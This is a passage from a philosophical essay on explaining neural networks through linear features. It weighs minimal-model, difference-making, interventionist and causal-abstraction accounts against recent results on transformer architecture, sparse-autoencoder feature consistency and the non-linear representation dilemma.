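Lange also suspects that the account is really a common features account. If systems behave alike because they all reach the same fixed point, then reaching it is a common feature. McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice object to something more specific. Common features theorists hold that a model explains because it is accurate in the required respects, so they give one answer to the questions of how accurate a model must be and what makes it explanatory. We can know that two systems share a fixed point without knowing which parts of a model must be accurate, so the shared fixed point can't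 be the answer to both questions.

That seems right about the definition, but Lange's suspicion is still partly right. Once averaging has shown that local interaction, conservation and symmetry are enough to produce the parabola, a physicist can explain the flow in one pipe by saying that the liquid has those features, and Strevens would accept that explanation. So the two accounts can lead to the same explanation of a single system, but they differ over what shows that it is a good one.

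Lange's remaining objection is that an explanation need not answer the three questions. He argues that a physicist who explains a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry has explained it, even if the audience then wonders why the symmetry holds. McKenna replies that, without answers, the match between the lattice gas and a real fluid might be a coincidence, so one could use the model to calculate or predict, but not to explain.

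Lange is right that an explanation built from true statements about one fluid need not show why other details are irrelevant, but McKenna is right that an explanation using a caricature must. If a model misdescribes most of a system, we need a reason to think that the errors don't matter. The explanation need not also show why different systems have the same features. For example, averaging does not show why water conserves momentum, but other parts of physics do, and the explanation of the parabola is no worse for relying on them.

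### A class of networks

For neural networks, the corresponding question is why many networks trained from different random weights or on different data show the same behaviour or develop the same internal structure. A researcher explaining why one network chose one verb can ignore this question, for the reason Lange gives. But people often make general claims, such as that language models represent grammatical number as a direction. Those claims describe a pattern across networks, and a few examples do not explain that pattern.

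The toy network from the last section chose "is" whenever L = 2f + 0.5r₁r₂ was above zero. Suppose a hundred networks all follow the rule L = 2f + g(r), where g is a function of the remainder that differs between networks but always stays between −0.25 and 0.25. With f = 4, L is at least 7.75, so all hundred choose "is". The model L = 2f describes none of these networks exactly, yet it gives the right choice for all of them. The limit on g shows why the differences between the networks are irrelevant, as averaging does for fluids. If we didn't know about the limit, we would know that the networks agree but not why.

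In the toy case, the limit is an assumption. For real networks, we need to explain why training or the network's design would produce such a limit, or the shared direction itself. The most direct attempt so far concerns the direction.

### Does the architecture force linear features?

The transformer is the design behind most current language models. Interpretability researchers have long been puzzled that simple linear tools find so much in such a nonlinear system. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design leaves no alternative, at least for some features. They start from four properties of standard transformers:

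- Each layer adds its output to a running activation, which later layers read.
- Two important steps are linear. One is the part of attention that determines what information moves from token to token. The other is the final step, which turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token.
- The network uses the same weights at every position in the text.
- The score of each token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation.

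They then call a feature "communicable" if it meets two conditions. First, it must take the same value in at least two different contexts, as when "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" both express France. Second, a linear step must be able to recover its value in every context. This means there is a list of weights w such that w·h(c), the strength of the activation h(c) along w, depends only on the feature's value in context c.

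Their theorem is that everything in the activation that is relevant to such a feature lies in one subspace, a flat slice of activation space that is the same in every context. This is because if the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activations must give the same result when multiplied by w, so they can differ only in directions at right angles to w. For example, if w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the activations (3.5, 1.5, 1.5) and (−1, 3.5, 0) both give 2.1, and their difference, (4.5, −2, 1.5), gives 0. For a feature with only two values, one direction is enough, and the activation splits into a strength times that direction plus everything else.

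Batterman and Rice ask for this type of argument. The proof does not depend on the training data, the random starting weights or the number of layers, so networks can differ in all of these without affecting the conclusion. Saurez and colleagues contrast the proof with earlier work that traced linear representations to the training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent, the usual training method.

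However, the "Invariant Subspace Necessity" theorem proves less than its name suggests. The definition of a communicable feature already requires that a linear step can recover it, so the theorem's conclusion that such a feature has a fixed direction or subspace is close to a restatement. The theorem doesn't address whether networks use *only* features of this kind, which is the claim that would matter for the remainder.

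Linear steps between layers do not guarantee it either. In the toy network, a linear step can carry r₁ and r₂ to a later layer, where a nonlinear part can multiply them. The network then uses the product, although no direction in the earlier activation represents it. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fail for features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the part of attention that determines which tokens draw on which. They also do not work out when a subspace reduces to a single direction.

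A model may have to score 50,000 tokens from an activation of about 4,000 numbers, so the tokens cannot all have directions at right angles to one another. Saurez and colleagues also argue that the most efficient solution is for tokens to share directions that stand for common attributes, as "cat" and "dog" might share a direction for mammals. As in superposition, sharing causes little interference if attributes rarely occur together. This makes shared directions a good solution, though it does not prove that training finds it.

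The theorem only partly helps with the remainder. Whatever lies at right angles to w has no effect on that linear reading, but a model makes many readings, and something irrelevant to one can matter to another. Most transformers also divide the activation by a measure of its overall spread before reading it. Saurez and colleagues prove that this preserves a feature's fixed direction but divides its strength by the spread, to which the remainder contributes. A large remainder can therefore weaken every feature, even if it doesn't lie along any of them.

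To test the role of linear readings, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Earlier work had shown that transformers trained on modular arithmetic tend to arrange the numbers in a circle. They replaced the transformer's linear final step with a small nonlinear network, which was right about 95 percent of the time on held-out problems. A linear probe trained on the same activations was right only about 20 percent of the time, and the numbers did not form a circle. In some runs with other random starts, the numbers did form a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

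This is decent evidence that a nonlinear final step makes linear structure optional, though it comes from one small task. The choice of explanandum also matters here. If a network can do the division with or without the circle, the circle is not what such networks have in common, so it cannot explain why they all get the answers right.

The team's other experiments test the prediction that the activation for the token "France" points in the direction of the France feature. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the activation for each class name with the activations for descriptions that never used the name. In the best attention head, the names' directions alone were enough to sort 84 percent of animals correctly into six classes. In GPT-2 Small the figure was 25 percent, against 17 percent for guessing. GPT-2 Small satisfies the same four architectural assumptions, so the architecture alone can't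 explain the larger model's success. Size or training must contribute something, and the theorem leaves out both of these details.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that each network has some fixed subspace for a feature, and that subspace depends on the network's own weights. Two transformers could both satisfy the theorem and have no features in common, so experiments are needed to find out whether features recur across networks.

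### Do the same features come back?

Most of the experiments take one network and train several autoencoders on it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights between runs. The order of an autoencoder's latents is arbitrary, so they paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Each latent has two directions, one for computing its strength and one for rebuilding the activation. They counted a latent as shared if both directions gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

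Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical autoencoder still appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the other run fired on fragments of longer words. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as autoencoders grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should treat the latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

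Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M, three runs for each setting, and averaged the similarity over all matched pairs. The best TopK autoencoders reached 0.80. About 83 percent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated the likeness of the automatically written descriptions of such pairs at 8.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones. Latents that fired on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million averaged a similarity of 0.51, while the few that fired on more than 26,700 per million averaged 0.96.

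The two sets of numbers conflict less than they seem to, because an average of 0.80 is compatible with many pairs falling below a strict threshold. Song and colleagues also used smaller autoencoders and picked the settings that gave the most consistent results. They still disagree with Paulo and Belrose about design. Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent type, while Paulo and Belrose found it more dependent on the random start than older types that penalize the total strength of the latents.

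Autoencoders trained on different amounts of data can also preserve a model's predictions almost equally well while many of their latents differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Those trained on 25 or 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, and those trained on 5 million did somewhat worse. For one TopK design, however, the share of latents that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion was only 2 percent at 5 million tokens, 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. For an older design, it rose from 28 to 47 percent.

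Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the latents of two autoencoders trained on different amounts of it will converge. The proof assumes that there is a single best set of latents, apart from their order, but whether such a set exists is the point at issue.

### Is the method at fault, or the network?

The network stayed the same in all these experiments, so if two autoencoders disagree about its features, the disagreement comes from the method. It doesn't follow that the network has a definite list of features that a better method would find, and the evidence suggests different answers for different latents.

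Autoencoders can miss the correct features even when a correct set exists. Song and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up a few of 80 known directions at a time, then trained autoencoders with 160 latents on them. The learned directions matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, but matched each other from run to run at only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can fit one feature about equally well, and which of them are used is a matter of chance. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, the two figures dropped to 0.75 and 0.60. If a network has more features than the autoencoder has latents, each run would find a different selection of real features, which would also explain why Paulo and Belrose's orphans were often meaningful.

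In other cases the network may not favour any particular set of directions. Suppose that one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region of activation space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). If we allow negative strengths for simplicity, both can rebuild every point in the region exactly. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so the two sets would have no features in common under the 0.7 rule. Sparsity favours one set only if the activations tend to lie along its directions. If the activations are spread evenly through the region, or around a circle like the days of the week, we can expect the two autoencoders to share only the region itself.

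In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random start and recorded how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about three quarters of the other runs, but many latents reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

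The unstable latents had little effect individually. The team removed four of them for every stable latent, because they fire less often, and this still harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. As a group, though, the unstable latents were not random. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one autoencoder did almost as well on the others. In artificial data with features confined to a small region, the autoencoders consistently recovered the region but divided it differently each time.

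The claim about a reproducible region needs some caution, because the unstable latents effectively fill about 60 percent of the dimensions in GPT-2's activations, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. The classifier's transfer is better evidence. Together with the artificial data, it makes it plausible that a shared region with no fixed directions explains much of the instability.

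If a latent does not recur across random starts, an explanation in linear features has reason not to treat it as a component of the network. When a researcher's account of some behaviour depends on an unstable latent, another researcher using a different random start might give a different but equally well-supported account, even though the choice of start should be irrelevant. An account that refers to a stable latent, or to a region that several autoencoders recover, does not have this problem.

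Recurrence isn't proof either, because a shared bias in the method can produce it. One study matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, which may partly explain the matches. Gerasimov and colleagues note that researchers have also obtained latents with plausible descriptions from networks that had learned nothing, because their weights were still random.

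Batterman and Rice's question is about differences between networks, for which there is much less evidence. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, which found that autoencoder features span similar spaces in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which identified corresponding features in models of different architectures. A failure to match features between two networks would be harder to interpret than a failure between two autoencoders trained on one network, because the networks might differ as well as the autoencoders. To attribute the failure to the networks, a researcher would first have to know how much two autoencoders disagree on each network alone. If the networks had different features, a linear explanation of one could still be correct, but there would be no pattern across networks for a minimal model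 to explain.

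## The interventionist view that explanations answer what-if questions

Researchers who study linear features often edit a network's activations and observe how the output changes. The theory of explanation closest to this practice is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in a 2003 book. On his view, we explain an outcome by saying what it depends on, so that we can tell how it would have differed if those things had been different.

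### What would change the outcome

For Woodward, a variable X causes a variable Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. A variable is anything that can take at least two values, and an intervention is an ideal experimental change to X that affects Y only through X. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

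To explain a particular event, one gives a generalization that connects X to Y and says what value X had. For the toy network that chooses between "is" and "are", the explanation might be that it chooses "is" whenever the feature f is above 0.125 and "are" whenever f is below −0.125, and that f was 4. With this explanation, we can also answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, such as what the network would have done if f had been 2 or −3.

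Most generalizations hold only over a certain range of interventions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a spring's pull grows in proportion to its extension until someone stretches it so far that it breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range. Woodward calls this property invariance, and he prefers more invariant generalizations because we can use them to answer more what-if questions. We can answer fewer with Galileo's rule that a falling stone gains speed in proportion to time than with Newton's law, which also lets us work out how the stone would fall from a great height or if the Earth had a different mass.

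Claims about features may also hold only over a limited range. A formula for the effect of f may hold at the values f takes on ordinary inputs but fail when someone steers f far beyond them, so it matters which values researchers test.

An explanation does not get better just because it applies to more cases. Suppose biologists explain how a neural circuit works in one kind of animal and then find the same circuit in many others. Woodward holds that their explanation of the original circuit has not improved, since they have learned nothing more about what its behaviour depends on. An interventionist can therefore accept an explanation of one network in terms of its features even if no other network has those features.

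### Entailing an outcome and changing it

Strevens counts a factor as relevant if the explanandum no longer follows from the premises without it. Woodward counts it as relevant if changing it would change the outcome. The two tests usually agree, as they do about the birth control pills.

The two accounts give different answers about Hall's network of five neurons, in which C makes E fire and also blocks A, which would otherwise have made E fire through B. Strevens's test seems to count A as relevant, because E's firing follows from A's firing and the wiring. Intervening on A correctly shows that it is irrelevant, since E fires whatever A does as long as C fires. But changing C alone gives the wrong answer, because if C had not fired, A would have made E fire through B. Woodward's more elaborate procedure for such cases is to hold B silent, as it actually was, and then change C. E then stops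 firing, so C is a cause.

When a researcher ablates a feature, another part of the network can take over, so the output stays the same even though the network was using the feature. To detect that use, the researcher has to hold the possible backups at their original values during the ablation.

The tests also differ over the remainder. Strevens would leave it out of an explanation of why the toy network chose "is" at f = 4, because the choice follows from f and the limit on the remainder's length. On Woodward's definition, the remainder is a cause of the choice in general, since changing it at f = 0.1 can flip the verb. The full formula, L = 2f + 0.5r₁r₂, answers more what-if questions than a rule that mentions only f. If answering more of these questions makes an explanation better, the explanation should include the remainder.

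### Does the finest description always win?

Brad Weslake and Laura Franklin-Hall raise this as a general objection. An explanation that treats the parts of a system as black boxes describes what each part outputs for a given input. A more detailed explanation also covers what would happen if the parts' inner workings were different. The most detailed description would then always be the best, and a biologist's explanation would always be worse than a physicist's.

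Franklin-Hall's *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a grid of black squares on a white background. Most people see grey smudges where the white lines cross. The classic explanation is that each light-sensitive cell in the eye excites the nerve cell next to it and inhibits that cell's neighbours. Nerve cells at the crossings have bright areas on four sides instead of two, so they receive more inhibition and the crossings look darker. This explanation treats every cell as a black box, yet it seems good, and adding the cells' chemistry would not obviously improve it.

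The objection is especially pressing for neural networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that the low-level causes of a network's behaviour are in one sense already known, because its weights and activations account for everything it does. These numbers alone do not give people the understanding they want, so the most detailed description is not always the best.

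One of Woodward's answers is a further standard, proportionality, which requires a description of the cause to specify when each outcome would occur and make no distinctions that don't affect the outcome. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. "The target was red" is a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other red too. By the same standard, "f is above 0.125" is a better explanation than "f = 4".

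Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, replies that this standard cannot choose between red and scarlet, because the result depends on what we contrast scarlet with. If the alternative is cyan, the variable has two values, and the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the values match its behavior one-to-one. The same problem arises in a neural network. If we contrast the exact activation for "The key to the cabinets" with the exact activation for "The keys to the cabinet", the two match "is" and "are" one-to-one, even though both activations include the whole remainder.

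Requiring the variable to cover every way the outcome might come about would rule out "red" too, if the pigeon would also peck when someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. The best cause would then be "red or food or tickling or stimulation". We could make this more reliable by adding the conditions that each item needs, such as enough light to see the target. Eventually the variable would describe every circumstance in which the pigeon pecks and explain almost nothing. The toy network's equivalent is "2f + 0.5r₁r₂ is above zero", which restates the choice of "is".

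Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some limit on which variables an explanation may use. One option is to allow only natural properties, but she suspects that philosophers would copy their list of natural properties from the sciences. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate, but this would not help much with a neural network, because a researcher can set any number in it to any value. Her own theory is that a good explanation cites causes that take little information to state and make the outcome robust. "f is above 0.125" does well by this standard because it is one short condition that guarantees "is" for every remainder of length at most 1.

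Woodward's other answer, from 2021, uses the idea of conditional irrelevance. Fine detail is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing it does not change the outcome while the coarser variables are held fixed. For example, once we know the temperature and pressure of a gas, learning the exact state of its molecules adds almost nothing to our knowledge of its other large-scale properties.

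In the toy network at f = 4, the remainder is conditionally irrelevant to the choice and nearly so to the score, which stays between 7.75 and 8.25. At f = 0.1, the remainder can decide the verb, so it is no longer conditionally irrelevant to the choice. In a real network, we can test for conditional irrelevance by holding the features fixed and swapping in the remainder from another input.

Conditional irrelevance handles the finest description better than proportionality does. The full formula still answers more questions, but at f = 4 none of the extra answers concern the verb. Conditional irrelevance does not rule out variables that are too broad, though, because once we fix whether 2f + 0.5r₁r₂ is above zero, everything else is irrelevant to the choice. Franklin-Hall's demand for a limit on variables therefore still applies, and it comes up again when researchers match networks to algorithms.

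### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the formal counterpart of interventionism for neural networks. Suppose we suspect that the toy network follows a simple algorithm that checks whether the subject is singular and then writes the matching verb. This algorithm is the high-level model, and its one internal variable, S, records whether the subject is singular. We also need an alignment map, which specifies the part of the activation that corresponds to S. Here we choose f and count positive values as singular.

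We test the match with interchange interventions. We run the network on one input, the base, and replace its f with the value from another input, the source, while leaving the base's remainder in place. In the algorithm, we replace the base's S with the source's, so the algorithm gives the verb that fits the source. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same verb.

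Take four inputs, on all of which the unedited network chooses the right verb:

| Input | f | 0.5r₁r₂ | L | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.24 | 7.76 | is |
| B | −3 | 0.24 | −5.76 | are |
| C | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | is |
| D | −0.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | are |

There are twelve ways to pick a base and a different source. The six swaps with A or B as the source all succeed, because f is then large enough to outweigh any remainder. With C as the source, the network should output "is". It does when the base is B (0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44), but not when the base is A or D (0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04). With D as the source, one swap succeeds and two fail in the same way. In total, eight of the twelve swaps succeed, an interchange accuracy of 67 percent. The network was right on every unedited input, so only the swaps show that f does not fully control the verb.

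Researchers usually learn the alignment map, and the standard method is distributed alignment search. It uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation of the activation space until swaps along certain directions have the effects that the algorithm predicts. A rotation is linear, so the method can only match a variable to a direction or a flat subspace.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a match of this kind is what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. An older account required the system's states to map onto the algorithm's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that, if any mapping will do, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Geiger et al. also require the mapping to respect interventions. We may redescribe the system in new variables without losing information, and then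 group those variables. The system implements the algorithm if every intervention on the algorithm then corresponds to an operation on the system with the same result.

Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. In earlier work, Geiger's team trained a network on this task and found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two checks. After they rotated the layer, they found both checks.

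This approach also explains what it means for part of a network to represent something. The part must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a network almost always follows the simple algorithm but treats one mismatched pair as a match. We can call that an error only if we prefer the simple algorithm to a more accurate one that includes the exception. A slightly inaccurate account of a network can therefore be worth keeping, which is also a reason not to include every weak input in a feature-based explanation.

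### Any network, any algorithm

The mapping need not be linear. Suppose we describe the toy network's activation by u = 2f + 0.5r₁r₂ together with r₁ and r₂. This loses no information, since f = (u − 0.5r₁r₂)/2. Now let u represent S. If we put C's value, u = 0.44, into A, then f becomes 0.34 and L is 0.68 − 0.24 = 0.44, so the network correctly outputs "is". All twelve swaps succeed, and interchange accuracy rises from 67 to 100 percent. But u is the network's final score, so we have only copied the source's answer into the base and learned nothing about how the network reaches it.

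Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. The team shows that this almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding.
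- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Because each activation belongs to only one input, one can build a map that works like a lookup table. It identifies the input, then stores the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the map's inverse converts the coordinates back into an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

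A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They repeated the experiment with the two pairs on a small three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply at the third layer, as in the original study. The drop suggested that the two checks were easier to find in earlier layers, but it disappeared with nonlinear maps. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80 percent accuracy. Accuracy for one algorithm, which copies the first object into an internal variable, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. The team thinks its nonlinear maps were too small for that algorithm.

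They also tested whether Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters could name the recipient in sentences where two people meet and one then gives the other something. The algorithm records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B and then picks the name that appears only once. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before any training. The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex map was almost perfect throughout training, while linear maps were close to perfect only after training.

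The team calls this the nonlinear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. If we allow any map, a perfect score is uninformative, and we have no principled way to choose a limit between the two.

### Why look only for directions?

Suppose a researcher reports that a model represents grammatical number along a direction, and that swaps along this direction nearly always change the verb. The restriction to a direction gives the report much of its content, because without it the researcher could have reached the same success rate on an untrained model. The restriction therefore needs its own justification, which the high success rate can't fully provide because the researcher searched only for directions.

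The network's design offers some justification, since later steps can easily use information that a linear step can recover. But the theorem of Saurez and colleagues does not cover information that a network uses by multiplying parts of an activation together.

In the Pythia results, accuracy with linear maps rose along with the model's own ability, as we would expect if these maps find something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot make it formal. But linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even they may supply part of the solution.

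Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They point out that an interventionist who cares only about control has no reason to object to complicated maps, since these let us change the network's answers predictably. They would say that the network implements the algorithm, but that this claim is weak and need not explain much. They want an explanation to help us predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the simple algorithm, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows that point up or down. A map that only memorizes the tested cases does not support such a prediction.

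Evidence supports this proposal. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on some names failed when tested on others. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find a model's internal variables and could then predict the model's behavior on altered versions of a task, for example when a price was in Turkish lira.

Prediction is a better limit on maps than linearity, because it is a reason to trust a map of any shape, and it can favour nonlinear maps. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's place in a list in the vector's length. Several places therefore share one line, and a linear map cannot separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but they expect the right limits to vary between systems and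 tasks. They also point to work from 2026 on more complex shapes that models naturally form.

Researchers can also limit how much a map can memorize. Those who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity years earlier. They tested whether a probe could learn arbitrary labels, plotted accuracy against complexity, and chose the probe that gave the shortest description of the data, but none of these methods settled which probe to use. Arora and colleagues applied the arbitrary-label test to causal abstraction in 2024. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, and using linear maps if there is an independent reason to expect linear features.

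### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Limiting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team matched the variables of each candidate algorithm directly to groups of neurons, without a learned nonlinear map.

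Researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to a network, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 different readings of what its neurons compute. Across many networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match, and larger networks had far more matches. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer matches, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

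These are toy networks, and larger ones trained on richer data might allow fewer alternatives. The team's one test in that direction used a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues allow that it may not matter if more than one algorithm matches a network, provided we only want to predict or control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An interventionist can view two matching algorithms in a similar way. Each correctly describes what happens when we edit the neurons it picks out, so they contradict each other only if we add that one of them is *the* algorithm the network uses.

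Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the set of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two accounts of a network that agree on every swap so far might make different predictions on new inputs, after further training, or when someone edits a different layer.

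## The objection that linear features distort what matters

The accounts discussed so far let an explanation omit something as long as we can separate it from what matters. Some philosophers of science think we often can't, because the falsehoods in a good model are found throughout it and many of them concern the factors that bring about the phenomenon being explained. If they are right, an explanation in terms of linear features might predict a network's output well and still misdescribe how the network produces it.

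### Models that do not come apart

Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that most accounts of simplified models, including Strevens's and Woodward's, rest on three assumptions:

- Target decomposition: in the real system, we can isolate the contribution of the relevant features from that of the irrelevant ones.
- Model decomposition: in the model, we can isolate the contribution of the accurate parts from that of the inaccurate ones.
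- Mapping: in a successful model, the accurate parts correspond to relevant features of the system, and the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

He argues that model decomposition and mapping often fail. He does not dispute target decomposition, because he thinks a theory of modelling should not depend on claims about how the world is built.

Rice's main example against model decomposition is the ideal gas law. Strevens treats its false assumptions, such as the absence of collisions, as marking what is irrelevant, while Rice examines their role in the derivation. To find how the molecules' speeds are distributed, physicists assume that the molecules move at random without interacting and that their velocities are statistically independent. The central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, then gives the distribution. Physicists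 cannot take this step without the false assumptions, so nobody can delete them and keep the accurate part. The geneticist R. A. Fisher borrowed the method for populations of organisms. He treated events in individual lives as random and independent, assumed an infinite population, and derived general laws without knowing anything about particular organisms.

Rice uses the Hardy–Weinberg model from genetics to argue against the mapping assumption. If two versions of a gene make up shares p and q of the gene pool, the model predicts that the proportions of organisms with two copies of the first version, one of each, and two copies of the second will be p², 2pq and q² in every later generation. The derivation assumes an infinite population that mates at random, without mutation, selection or migration. Mutation, selection and migration all affect which genes spread in real populations, so the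 model misdescribes difference-makers.

Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, adds a case from physics. To explain abrupt changes such as boiling, physicists treat a substance as if it had infinitely many molecules. With any finite number of molecules, the equations contain no true jump, so the false assumption concerns the process that produces the change.

Quantum chemistry has similar cases. Chemists explain the unusual stability of benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, with a simple model in which six electrons spread around the ring without interacting. Their total energy is 6α + 8β, where α is the energy of an electron that stays at one atom and β, a negative number, reflects how much moving between neighbouring atoms lowers that energy. Three separate double bonds would have a higher energy, 6α + 6β, and so be less stable. Real electrons repel one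 another strongly, and this repulsion affects the molecule's stability, so the model leaves out something that matters.

Rice concludes that many models are "holistically distorted" and that we should judge each one as a whole. He justifies using them by appeal to universality, as he and Batterman did for minimal models. We can use the ideal gas model to learn how pressure depends on temperature because real gases show the same dependence, even if they do so for different reasons. Rice also thinks scientists may rely on universality before anyone has explained it. Unexplained universality is a weak standard for an explanation of a neural network, since two systems can agree on every case so far and differ on the next.

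### How a difference-maker theorist can reply

A defender of Strevens can answer several of these examples by saying more exactly what the model explains. Chance typically changes a gene's share by about √(pq/2N) in one generation, where N is the number of breeding organisms. With a share of p = 0.6, this is 4.9 percentage points for 50 organisms and 0.15 points for 50,000. Suppose we want to explain why the share stays within one point of 60 percent for a generation. Chance makes no difference to this in the large population, where the model's "infinite" loosely means "large enough", but it does in the small one, so the model fails to explain that case. Over thousands of generations small changes add up, so even for the large population the model explains only the short run.

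The same reply works for boiling. A cup of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, and the equations for that many molecules give a change so steep that no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. If we want to explain the steep change that people observe, the infinite number of molecules again stands for a very large one.

The reply is weaker for benzene. Chemists usually choose β to fit measurements, so its value absorbs some of the effect of repulsion. The model then gives roughly the right stability using a value of β that doesn't quite represent the quantity β is supposed to represent.

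Rice could answer that these replies concern the results, while his argument concerns the derivation. But we can show that a falsehood is harmless without removing it from the derivation, as physicists do when they compare the ideal gas law with more accurate equations. Renormalization, on which he relies, also sorts the properties of a fluid into relevant and irrelevant ones, which is target decomposition. He is right, though, that we cannot tell from a model's success alone which of its parts are accurate.

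Angela Potochnik's objection is harder to answer with a calculation. On her account, what an explanation includes depends on the interests of whoever is asking, and its falsehoods need not be limited to irrelevant factors. But Rice reports that she still requires an explanation to account for every factor that significantly influences the probability of the event.

Her view fits much of the work on linear features. Someone who builds a monitor for harmful requests needs a direction that tracks harm, and may not care how the model uses it. The same direction could be a poor basis for explaining why the model refuses. But a description that distorts the mechanism fails if its purpose is to explain that mechanism.

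### Whether a network comes apart

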